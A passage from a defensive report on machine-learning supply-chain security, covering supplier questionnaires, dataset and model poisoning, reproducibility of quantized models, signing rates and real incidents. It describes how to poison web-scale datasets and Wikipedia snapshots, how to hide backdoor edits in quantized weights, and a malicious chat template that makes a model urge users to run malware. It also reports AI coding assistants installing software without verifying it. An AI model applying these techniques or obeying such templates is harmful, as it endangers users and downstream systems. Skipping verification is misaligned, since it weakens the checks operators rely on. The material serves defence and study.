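| Encrypts data in transit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Checks the background of new staff | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Limits and logs write access | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Records a hash when data arrives | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **0.625** | **0.35** |

The same broker gets 62.5% or 35%, depending on weights that the buyer chose by judgement. An average can also hide a serious gap. On a form with 50 equally weighted questions, a contractor that lets every employee edit customers' model weights can still score 98%. The triage company should therefore require suppliers to pass a few specific questions, whatever their total score.

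Irrelevant questions are another source of error. The *AI Verify Sample Report*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has 85 checks, of which 32 are marked "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". The pass rate is 38% if only "yes" counts as a pass, 52% if the inapplicable checks are left out, and 66% if they are counted as passes. The foundation does require documentary evidence for each "yes", which makes its answers more trustworthy than those on an ordinary form.

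### What an answer can reveal

An honest "no" shows that the supplier lacks a practice, and the company can then ask the supplier to adopt it or choose another supplier. A missing record is also informative, because if the broker can't say who had access to a file in March, it couldn't trace a poisoned message to its source either.

A dishonest supplier can write what the buyer hopes to read. Detailed questions make this harder, because invented names, dates and hashes have to agree with each other and with the delivered files. The supplier can still give false answers, particularly about something like an access log, which it can edit before sending.

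Rewording a question can't reveal a breach that the supplier hasn't noticed. If a stranger added the thermometer messages through a stolen account, the broker would still list its six employees in good faith. For such breaches, asking how the supplier would notice an intruder is more useful than asking whether there has been one.

Answers may also cover less of the supplier's business than the buyer assumes. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* points out that large companies' answers on its insurance questionnaire are less likely to describe the whole network, because one person can't easily see all of it. A big cloud contractor might describe its main data centre accurately but leave out a small team elsewhere that converts the triage company's weights.

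### How far buyers trust the answers

Most buyers use questionnaires, but many doubt the answers. In the Cyentia Institute's *2020 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, a survey of 154 professionals, 84% of programmes used questionnaires, but only 34% of respondents believed the answers. RiskRecon, which ran the survey with the institute, reported that at 81% of firms, at least three quarters of suppliers passed without exceptions. Only 14% of respondents were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. When most suppliers pass, a questionnaire does little to help buyers choose between them.

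In the 2024 survey, 4% of the 112 respondents, or four or five people, were highly confident that answers matched reality. The two surveys asked different questions, so this figure doesn't show a fall from the earlier 14%. Respondents who weren't highly confident may also still have thought that most answers were true. RiskRecon also sells security ratings, based largely on outside observation of suppliers' systems, so it benefits if customers lose faith in questionnaires. The share of organisations using such ratings rose from 42% to 61% between the surveys.

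ProcessUnity, which sells software for assessing suppliers, commissioned a larger survey of 1,465 people from the Ponemon Institute. Of those surveyed, 53% rated their assessments as effective at reducing the chance of a breach through a supplier, but 51% said they didn't measure effectiveness. Confidence was higher in large organisations (66%) than in smaller ones (40%), yet 89% of the large organisations and 92% of the smaller ones had suffered at least one breach or security incident through a supplier in the past year.

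ProcessUnity takes this as a sign that confidence is higher than the results justify, but large organisations usually have many more suppliers, so a similar rate of incidents could mean that their assessments help. Testing this would require comparing similar suppliers with and without an assessment.

Subcontractors get less attention than direct suppliers. In the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, 23% of respondents said their organisations assess subcontractor risk generally, and another 19% said they do so only for critical suppliers. In the triage example, most buyers would not have asked about the labelling company's subcontractor.

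### Comparing answers with an inspection

All these surveys measure opinion. A direct test would be to have an independent inspector check a supplier's answers. A poll of universities by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, suggests that many buyers could do this but don't. In the poll, 71% of respondents said their institutions require suppliers to complete questionnaires, while 40% said they audit or inspect suppliers.

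A supplier's self-assessment can be very far from the truth, even when it is an exact number on an official form backed by legal penalties. US defence contractors score themselves against a list of security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company didn't correct the official record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The case became public because it went badly wrong, so it can't show how often suppliers overstate their scores.

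Suppliers can also give misleading answers without lying. Braz and Bacchelli's survey of developers suggested that people tend to give the desired answer when the question makes it obvious. This is another reason to ask for a record of what the supplier did.

### Insurance claims as a test

Insurers are unusually well placed to compare answers with outcomes, since they collect answers before an incident and claims after it. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the parent of the insurance broker Marsh, combined its claims data with self-assessment forms of several hundred questions each. Its analysts gave each control a "signal strength" based on how closely it was associated with fewer incidents.

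The association means that the answers contain some real information, since forms filled in at random wouldn't have predicted anything. But the effects can be modest. In later work, described in Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges key cybersecurity control reducing cyber risk*, organisations that regularly practised their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. If 10 in 100 companies without such drills had an incident, about 9 in 100 with drills would. Companies that hold drills probably take other precautions too, so the drills may account for only part of the difference.

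The same research found that having a control was not enough. Marsh stressed that companies need to deploy controls throughout the organisation and configure them properly, according to *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls* (Beard, 2025). One participant in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* similarly preferred to know how effective a company's controls were against the risks it faced. A form that asks only whether a control exists does not show how well it is implemented or how effective it is.

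Aon found that questionnaire answers were more strongly related to attacks at small and medium-sized companies than at large ones. It suggested that this is partly because large networks are hard to cover, and partly because attackers put more effort into tailoring attacks to large companies, while smaller ones fall to common weaknesses that a standard form is likely to include. Poisoning a particular broker's dataset would be closer to a tailored attack, so a questionnaire may work less well against it.

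A larger obstacle to applying these results at B1 and B4 is that the insurance studies test whether a company's answers predict incidents at that same company, while the triage company needs to know whether the broker's answers predict a compromise in the data it delivers. A poisoned dataset may cause the broker no loss, and hence no claim. None of these surveys or insurance studies compares machine learning suppliers' answers about datasets or weights with an independent inspection, so they provide no detection rate for a questionnaire at either boundary.

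### When a false answer pays

Applicants for insurance have a reason to exaggerate their security, because better security can lower their premium. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this as a game between a policyholder, who may misstate its security, and an insurer, which decides whether to pay for an audit after an incident. The outcome depends on the discount, the cost of the audit and the size of the loss.

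Its figures allow a rough calculation. For information companies, the paper uses a yearly incident rate of 0.015 and a median loss of $170,000. Suppose the insurer audits a share *p* of claims and refuses to pay anyone who lied. The expected yearly cost of lying is then

0.015 × *p* × $170,000

This comes to $2,550 if the insurer audits every claim and $510 if it audits one in five. A purely selfish company would lie for any discount above that amount. The calculation leaves out prosecution and reputational damage, and some losses are far larger than the median, so the real deterrent should be stronger.

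The broker's position is similar. A false "yes" could win it a contract worth much more than a premium discount, and the triage company might never discover the lie, because backdoors are hard to find and harder to trace. A right to inspect deters lying only if the broker expects somebody to use it. Inspecting one or two randomly chosen suppliers a year would give the broker more reason to expect an inspection.

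Insurers have tried a stricter approach. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes application forms which warned that knowingly giving false information is a crime in many American states. Applicants attached written security policies, test results and audited accounts, and the insurer then inspected their buildings, staff procedures and networks. An inspection costs far more than a questionnaire, so the triage company could reserve it for the quantization contractor.

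### The US government's self-attestation form

The largest recent experiment with supplier self-reports took place in the United States. After a 2021 executive order, the White House budget office, OMB, told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed certain secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the policy to September 2022 and the approval of the standard form to March 2024.

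On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement. Its memo called the policy "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies now set their own requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), they may still use the form and ask for a bill of materials, but neither is required. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

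Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes part of OMB's reasoning in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode's main concern, Lipner writes, was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. Lipner did not find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme already produces the necessary evidence. That is probably true of large software firms, but a small data broker might have to create the records from scratch. A buyer has good reason to want those records anyway.

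The form was in use for less than two years, a short time to prove anything about rare attacks. It covered how companies develop software, so an agency would have learned little from it about where a training dataset came from. Each agency now sets its own requirements, so suppliers may have to complete several forms instead of one.

### Is it just paperwork?

The criticism is stronger when suppliers answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions and nobody reads the replies. Staff who spend 40 hours on such a form could have used that time to reread messages or repeat a conversion. There are still reasons to keep a questionnaire, even if its answers catch few attacks.

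Written answers can help establish liability. If the broker states in the contract that no subcontractor can change its data, the triage company has a much better claim if that statement turns out to be false. This compensates the company after the damage but does little for a patient who stayed at home with a heart attack. The MORSECORP settlement suggests that a written score can have consequences years later.

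A questionnaire also helps the company build an inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance wants model providers to keep a current list of everyone involved in developing, training and running their models, including data providers and hosting companies. If a labelling firm is reported to have been compromised, a company with such a list can find out in minutes whether its product is affected, instead of first having to write to all its suppliers.

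The form can also establish whom to call. In the Ponemon Sullivan Report's survey, only 41% of respondents said their suppliers alert them to security incidents. The triage company should ask for a promise to report incidents by a fixed deadline, a named security contact, and a phone number that someone answers at night, which it can check by calling.

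## Measurements of public datasets and model repositories

Anyone can download and examine a public dataset or model, whereas the triage company has to trust what its broker says about a private dataset. Researchers have used this access to count how many public datasets and models have a hash or signature, how many still match it, and how many an outsider could rebuild.

### Datasets that are lists of addresses

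Publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. This way, publishers don't have to store hundreds of terabytes or redistribute other people's photographs. But whoever controls an address can change the image after the list is released.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe split-view poisoning, an attack in which a later user of a dataset gets different images from the ones its publisher saw at the same addresses. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, by buying domain names that lapsed when their owners stopped paying for them. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

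An attacker needs even less than that share. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen, as intended, in 60% of attempts. A variant of the attack meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

People were still downloading these lists years after publication. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

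The triage company could face the same problem at B1 if its broker delivered links to forum posts instead of the posts themselves.

### What a strict hash check throws away

As a defence, the publisher can hash each image when compiling the list and print the hash beside the address. The user's download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack if the publisher computed the hash before the attacker took over the address.

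But honest website owners also resize, crop and re-save their pictures, and any of these edits changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023.

| Images | Number | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| On the original list | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
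| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A strict check would reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million live images, or about 62%. Almost all of these rejections are probably false alarms. Among the domains that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images, the researchers found only one where a new owner had replaced the pictures, in this case with an advertisement.

The same hash function causes hardly any false alarms at B5, where the release should never change in transit. On the open web, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, and a developer who needs the data has a strong reason to turn the check off. Keeping a private copy of the first download avoids losing more images each year, but it doesn't help if an attacker replaced some of them before that download.

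### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is supposed to change little or not at all when a picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records which squares are lighter than average. A resized photograph gives almost the same pattern, so a perceptual hash check would keep many of the images that a SHA-256 check rejects. COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, includes perceptual hashes for this reason.

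Perceptual hashes tolerate changes such as resizing a photograph, but this tolerance also helps an attacker. As with a CRC-32 checksum, the attacker can adjust a malicious file until it produces the expected value. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind and conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. The hashes might still help a publisher find images that have changed by accident.

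### Few download programs checked

Of the ten datasets in the original study, only FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of celebrity faces, had cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither came with an official download program, so users relied on third-party scripts. Of the six most popular scripts for each dataset, Carlini and colleagues found only one that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program to check them.

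The researchers wrote to the publishers of all ten datasets. The publishers of six then added SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, its successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION lists. The larger LAION lists had previously offered hashes of only the address and caption, which would still match if someone replaced the picture. The researchers also added a hash check, off by default, to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

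Three more large datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out in 2023 after the first version of the paper, and none included cryptographic hashes. The warning seems to have worked best on the people who received it directly.

### A snapshot that preserves vandalism

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which hashes don't address. It forbids developers from crawling the live site, so they train on official snapshots. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot program copies an article first, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

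To exploit this, an attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, at about the same speed each time, and finished in just under a day. If *t*₀ is the start time, which Wikipedia publishes, and *t*ᵢ is the time at which a program copies article *i*, then

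*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ′ − *t*₀′)

where the primes mark the times from the previous snapshot. An article that the program reached nine hours after the last start will probably come up about nine hours after the next one. Wikipedia doesn't publish the copying time of each article, but an attacker can work it out from which edits appear in the previous snapshot. Most of the researchers' predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

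Carlini and colleagues also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

These figures come from records of past edits, because the researchers changed nothing on Wikipedia. The figures don't account for Wikipedia blocking someone who makes thousands of edits in a day, so poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia is unlikely in practice. Someone who wanted to change only the advice on chest pain would need far fewer edits.

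The hash of the completed snapshot covers the vandalised text too, so a developer's copy will pass the hash check with the false medical advice still in it.

The paper suggests two defences. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism on the English site lasted about 2.5 hours on average, so a randomly timed edit would have about a 1 − 2.5/24 chance of being gone by the time its article was copied, which the paper gives as 89.5%. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each article for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing the snapshot. Moderators would then catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait.

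An attacker could get around either defence by restoring the edit from new accounts, choosing an article that few people watch, or writing something false that looks reasonable. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Developers can also protect themselves without waiting for a change to the snapshots by comparing each snapshot with the articles' later edit histories and removing text that editors soon deleted.

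### Rebuilding a quantized model

Public model repositories have the triage company's B4 problem on a much larger scale. Most people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantized version, often made by someone other than the original developer. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public model repository, writes that these intermediaries now "steer a meaningful portion" of what typical users can run.

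A user could check a quantized file by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. This already works well for ordinary software: in one release of Debian Linux, more than 96% of packages come out identical when somebody rebuilds them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether the same is possible for models. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no weights. For the remaining 198, they looked for four things:

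- the full-precision weights
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one, which contains statistics from sample text that tell the conversion program which weights to round most carefully
- the version of the conversion program
- the environment that produced the program, such as the compiler and its settings

None of the 198 repositories had a complete record, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or environment. Nineteen repositories listed the version on their description pages, but no page fully described the environment.

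An outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any importance matrix for 148 of the repositories, or for 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision file. The result of zero therefore reflects poor record-keeping, and it may still be possible to rebuild many of the files.

### Two missing settings

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. They reproduced only one using just the information on the description pages. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the usual type in servers and PCs, and five on an Arm processor.

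One missing setting was the precision of each tensor (block of weights). A file labelled "4-bit" usually keeps some tensors at higher precision, and publishers differ in which ones they choose. For one small model, the researchers could reproduce none of the 23 published versions from the label alone, but reproduced all 23 after copying the list of precisions from each file's header.

The other was a compiler setting that controls rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps two significant digits and rounds after each step would work out 1.2 × 1.4 − 1.6 by turning 1.68 into 1.7, which gives 0.1. If it did the multiplication and subtraction together and rounded only at the end, it would give 0.08. Some processors combine the two steps and others don't. The conversion program uses calculations like this to choose a scale for each group of weights, so a tiny difference can change the stored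 numbers.

With default settings, two computers given the same model produced different files for three of the four quantization types in the test. Turning off the combined calculation made the two computers' files identical for all four types. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. In September 2026, a proposal to turn off the combined calculation by default in llama.cpp, the program that performs the conversion, was still waiting for approval.

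The one file the researchers couldn't reproduce on x86 came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depended on the particular processor that built the program. On Arm, two more files couldn't be reproduced, only because they stored blocks of zeros differently, which didn't affect the models' behaviour.

### Why signing the original weights isn't enough

A signature on the original weights *w* doesn't cover the quantized file *q*, which depends on much more than *w*:

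*q* = *Q*(*w*, *r*, *c*, *m*, *e*)

Here *r* is the list of precisions, *c* the importance matrix, *m* the tokenizer and other settings stored in the file, and *e* the environment. A trusted signature on *w* doesn't show which *q* to accept. The contractor's signature on *q* would show only that the contractor approved it, so somebody has to repeat the conversion.

Requiring a rebuilt model to match the original exactly leaves no room for hidden changes, but honest rebuilds can differ slightly. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about two million small random changes among the differences that a verifier would have to tolerate. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. They slightly altered the weights for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

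### What the contractor should record at B4

The triage company's questionnaire already asks the contractor for the hashes of the weights it received and the file it returned, and for the conversion program's version and settings. To allow an exact rebuild, the contractor should add the following details and sign the whole record.

| What to add | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Precision of every tensor | A label such as "4-bit" leaves this open |
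| The importance matrix and its hash | Recalculating the matrix can give different numbers |
| Compiler, processor type and rounding setting | Any of these can change the output |
| Hashes of the tokenizer, prompt template and other settings | The finished file contains these too |

The contractor has to hand over the importance matrix itself. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using their version instead changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

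The conversion program writes the matrix's location on the contractor's disk into the header, so two untampered conversions can have different whole-file hashes. The company should therefore compare the tensors separately from the rest of the file, then check the tokenizer, template and other settings against their own hashes.

Unlike most users of public models, the triage company already has the original weights, so it could repeat the conversion itself. Liu and Tsai used one Apple computer and one workstation for models of up to 14 billion weights, so repeating it need not be expensive.

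Even an exact match can't rule out a backdoor already in the original weights. The contractor also chooses the importance matrix, and a successful rebuild doesn't show that the choice was harmless.

### Exact copies that don't work

A file can pass all these checks and still be useless. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, though higher-precision versions of the same models worked properly.

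Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and every tensor matched. The files were undamaged and the conversion had followed its recipe correctly, but the recipe didn't suit those models. For one model, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three precision levels.

An earlier version of the study wrongly gave faulty conversions as the cause, because it compared the files with others made from a different recipe. A company that picks the wrong reference file at B4 could make the same mistake and accuse an honest contractor of tampering.

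A short test catches this kind of failure. Patodiya's 15-task test took about 30 seconds per file, and a sample of 66 files that passed it contained no broken ones. The triage company could run a fixed set of symptom descriptions through every quantized model it receives, which would reveal a model that had stopped working but probably not a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### How many models are signed

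The most detailed count of signatures on Hugging Face is from 2023. It appears in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which compares Hugging Face with three repositories for other kinds of software.

| Repository | What it holds | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
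| Docker Hub | Container images, which bundle a program with what it needs to run | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, people had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and only 296 of the signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 changes. A valid signature covered only one change to a model's files, and earlier changes might have been unsigned.

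Differences between repositories suggest that signing would improve if repositories required signatures, as Maven Central does, or had a built-in signing tool that leaves little room for error, as Docker Hub does. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing in any of the repositories. On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the invalid signatures involved a problem with the public key, such as a key that had expired or could not be found.

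These figures are old for such a fast-growing field. The OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The tool and the signing by publishers such as NVIDIA have probably raised the overall share of signed models, but neither provides a new signing rate for Hugging Face.

Future counts of signatures will need to separate automatic ones from those that people make themselves. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of 869,437 code changes, but on fewer than 10% of the changes that actual users pushed. If repositories start signing every upload automatically, the share of signed models could jump even if publishers are no more careful than before.

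Records of where models come from are also incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% named their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model, although some of the others may not have had one. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Fewer than a third of each group traced a model's history further back than its immediate parent, so most would not find a poisoned model two steps back.

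### How many users verify

There appears to be no public count of how many people check a model's signature before loading it. The available evidence, from the software that delivers models and from ordinary software packages, suggests that few do.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, an open-source system for running models on groups of servers. When a new server starts, KServe usually downloads the model from online storage and loads it without verifying anything. Operators who want to check signatures must set this up by hand.

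The time needed to check a model's hash is a poor reason to omit the check. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for hashing it afterwards. A proposal to build verification into KServe was under review in July 2026. With a check like that at B5, the triage company wouldn't have to rely on an engineer remembering to run a command.

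AI coding assistants now do some of the downloading, and they rarely check what they download. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked three models to install six pieces of research software in 1,920 trials. Some copies came with valid signatures or other proof of origin, and others had signatures from the wrong identity. The assistants opened some of this material before installing in only nine trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. In a smaller test, three stronger models didn't verify anything either.

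The assistants were installing software, and Shan's results might have been different if the request had mentioned security. But an engineer at B2 who tells an assistant to "install this model" probably won't mention security either. Shan recommends building verification into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens regardless of what the model does.

Automatic checks can raise false alarms. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied an optional rule in pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. The rule blocks a release if its proof of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects that had turned the rule on. In tests, it blocked 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had uploaded by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular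 packages, and 994 projects had added an exception for that fix.

The rule also needs an earlier release with good proof of origin to compare the new release against. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had one, so the rule could not have flagged the attacks on the rest.

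## Incidents in which a compromise crossed a boundary

Counts of missing hashes and signatures show only how exposed public repositories are. Six incidents from 2022 to 2026 provide some evidence of how attackers get in and what reveals them. Four involve ordinary software that machine learning products depend on, one involves models that attackers published themselves, and one is a break-in at Hugging Face. In the triage example, all six compromises would arrive at B2, where engineers download software and models.

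### An impostor among PyTorch's packages

PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building and training models. The project publishes a nightly build, an unfinished version with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux needed a helper package, torchtriton, which the project kept in its own repository. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyTorch explains that the standard installer gave priority to the public repository, so people who installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the other package instead.

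The fake package contained a program that collected login keys, system details and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only if the user's code explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. PyTorch's stable versions didn't use the package. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. An affected company would still have had to replace its keys, since it couldn't check that claim.

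The installer compares each download with a hash, but it gets the hash from the repository that supplies the file, so the fake package passed the check. Comparing the download with a hash of PyTorch's own copy of torchtriton would have stopped the installation. Users of nightly builds have little reason to keep such hashes, because the files change often.

PyTorch learned of the fake package on the afternoon of 30 December, about five days after the first affected installations. In its statement, the project didn't explain who noticed the package or how. It then renamed its helper package and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Registering the original name in advance would have prevented the attack with almost no effort. A questionnaire could have prompted this if it had included a question about which of the project's private package names were still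 unclaimed in public repositories.

PyTorch also published the SHA-256 hash of the malicious program. Administrators could search their machines for files with that hash, and a match meant the program was present.

### A release that differed from its source

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on almost every Linux system, including many servers that train and run models. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes for more than two years, won the trust of the volunteer who ran the project, and gained the right to publish releases. The versions of 24 February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor. On affected machines, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

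Most of the backdoor was in the public source repository, disguised as damaged test files for the decompression software. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download and build, so a reviewer who read only the repository would not have seen the code that turned the test files into a backdoor. The project also had few reviewers, and Jia Tan could add changes without anyone else's approval.

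Signatures and hashes didn't expose the backdoor, because Jia Tan had signed the archives as a legitimate maintainer and every distribution received exactly the files that had been published. Building the archive twice and comparing the results wouldn't have exposed it either, since both builds would have contained the same backdoor.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund published the discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but few production systems.

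Comparing the release archive with the repository could have exposed the change on the first day. But such archives normally include automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so legitimate releases also fail an exact comparison. Distributions can avoid this problem by building directly from the repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the activating instructions in the public source, where a reviewer might have seen them, although many reviewers miss unfamiliar flaws.

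Asking how many people maintained xz, and whether they checked each other's work, would have revealed the underlying weakness. But companies seldom send questionnaires to volunteers, who have no obligation to answer.

### A true provenance record for a bad package

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. On 4 December 2024, its automated release system published a version containing a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Attackers had inserted the malicious code during the build, so it never appeared in the source repository, and nobody reviewing the project's code could have seen it.

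Ultralytics had better controls than most projects. The compromised package came with a signed provenance record that correctly showed the project's own build system had produced it. PyPI's analysis of the attack describes how such records helped investigators trace the malicious code to the build system, but the records didn't protect people who had already installed the package.

The first malicious version stayed online for about 12 hours. Users noticed a problem, and one reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code in the project's GitHub repository. The maintainers hadn't yet found the cause, so when they published a replacement, their build system inserted the malicious code again.

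On 7 December the attackers published two more versions, this time with an old access token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no provenance record, so a user who required one would have rejected them but accepted the two earlier versions.

Comparing the package with the repository, which was awkward for xz, worked well here because most files in a Python package should be identical to those in the repository. If a program had made this comparison before publication, the first version might never have been released. A questionnaire could have dealt with the token by asking for a list of every credential that could publish a release.

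### Stolen credentials and a security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through a single interface. People download it about 3.4 million times a day, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of the package on PyPI. The group had obtained a maintainer's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds.

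The malicious versions of litellm stole passwords and keys. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, notes that installing the later version was enough to trigger the theft, while the malicious code in the earlier one ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package.

The security scanner was a control, and it would probably have counted in LiteLLM's favour on a supplier questionnaire. But a scanner is also third-party software, and it often runs on machines that hold publishing credentials. The triage company should therefore pin its security tools to exact versions, as it does with other packages, and give them no access to credentials they don't need.

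A bug in the attackers' malware exposed the theft. At FutureSearch, an AI company, a plugin for the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and had installed it automatically. The malware then started more and more copies of itself until the machine crashed. When the company's staff investigated, they found that the new version of LiteLLM had no corresponding release on GitHub. Without the bug, the attack could well have lasted longer.

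Red Sky Alliance puts the exposure at about three hours. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of nearly five and a half hours. At an even rate of 3.4 million downloads a day, people would have downloaded LiteLLM about 425,000 times in three hours and 760,000 times in the longer window. Many of those downloads would have been older versions, so probably far fewer were malicious.

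A list of pinned hashes would have kept the malicious versions out until somebody updated the list. The list has to include indirect dependencies too, because LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's machine as a dependency of another program.

### A trigger added after the upload

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes attackers who didn't need to steal anyone's account. The security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and, on 26 November 2026, found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. Those five had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

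All five malicious models were GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five were about one in 45,000. Faisal also reports a later count of 2,807 downloads. The headline on Düzgün's report calls the downloads "victims", but one person can download a file several times and never run it. The number of infected computers is unknown.

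Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k. Both files contained a Windows program for spying on the user and stealing passwords, stored in a part of the file that model-loading software ignores. The program could start only if the user ran a command that unpacked and launched it. An altered chat template, a small script inside the model file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, instructed the model to begin every answer with that command.

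Mir2k added the trigger only after the models had been online for several days, so the protection a pinned hash offered depended on when the user recorded it:

| Date in November 2026 | What Mir2k did | What a user who pinned the file that day would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 | Uploaded the two models with clean templates | The hidden program without the trigger |
| 26 | Changed both templates | The hidden program and the trigger |

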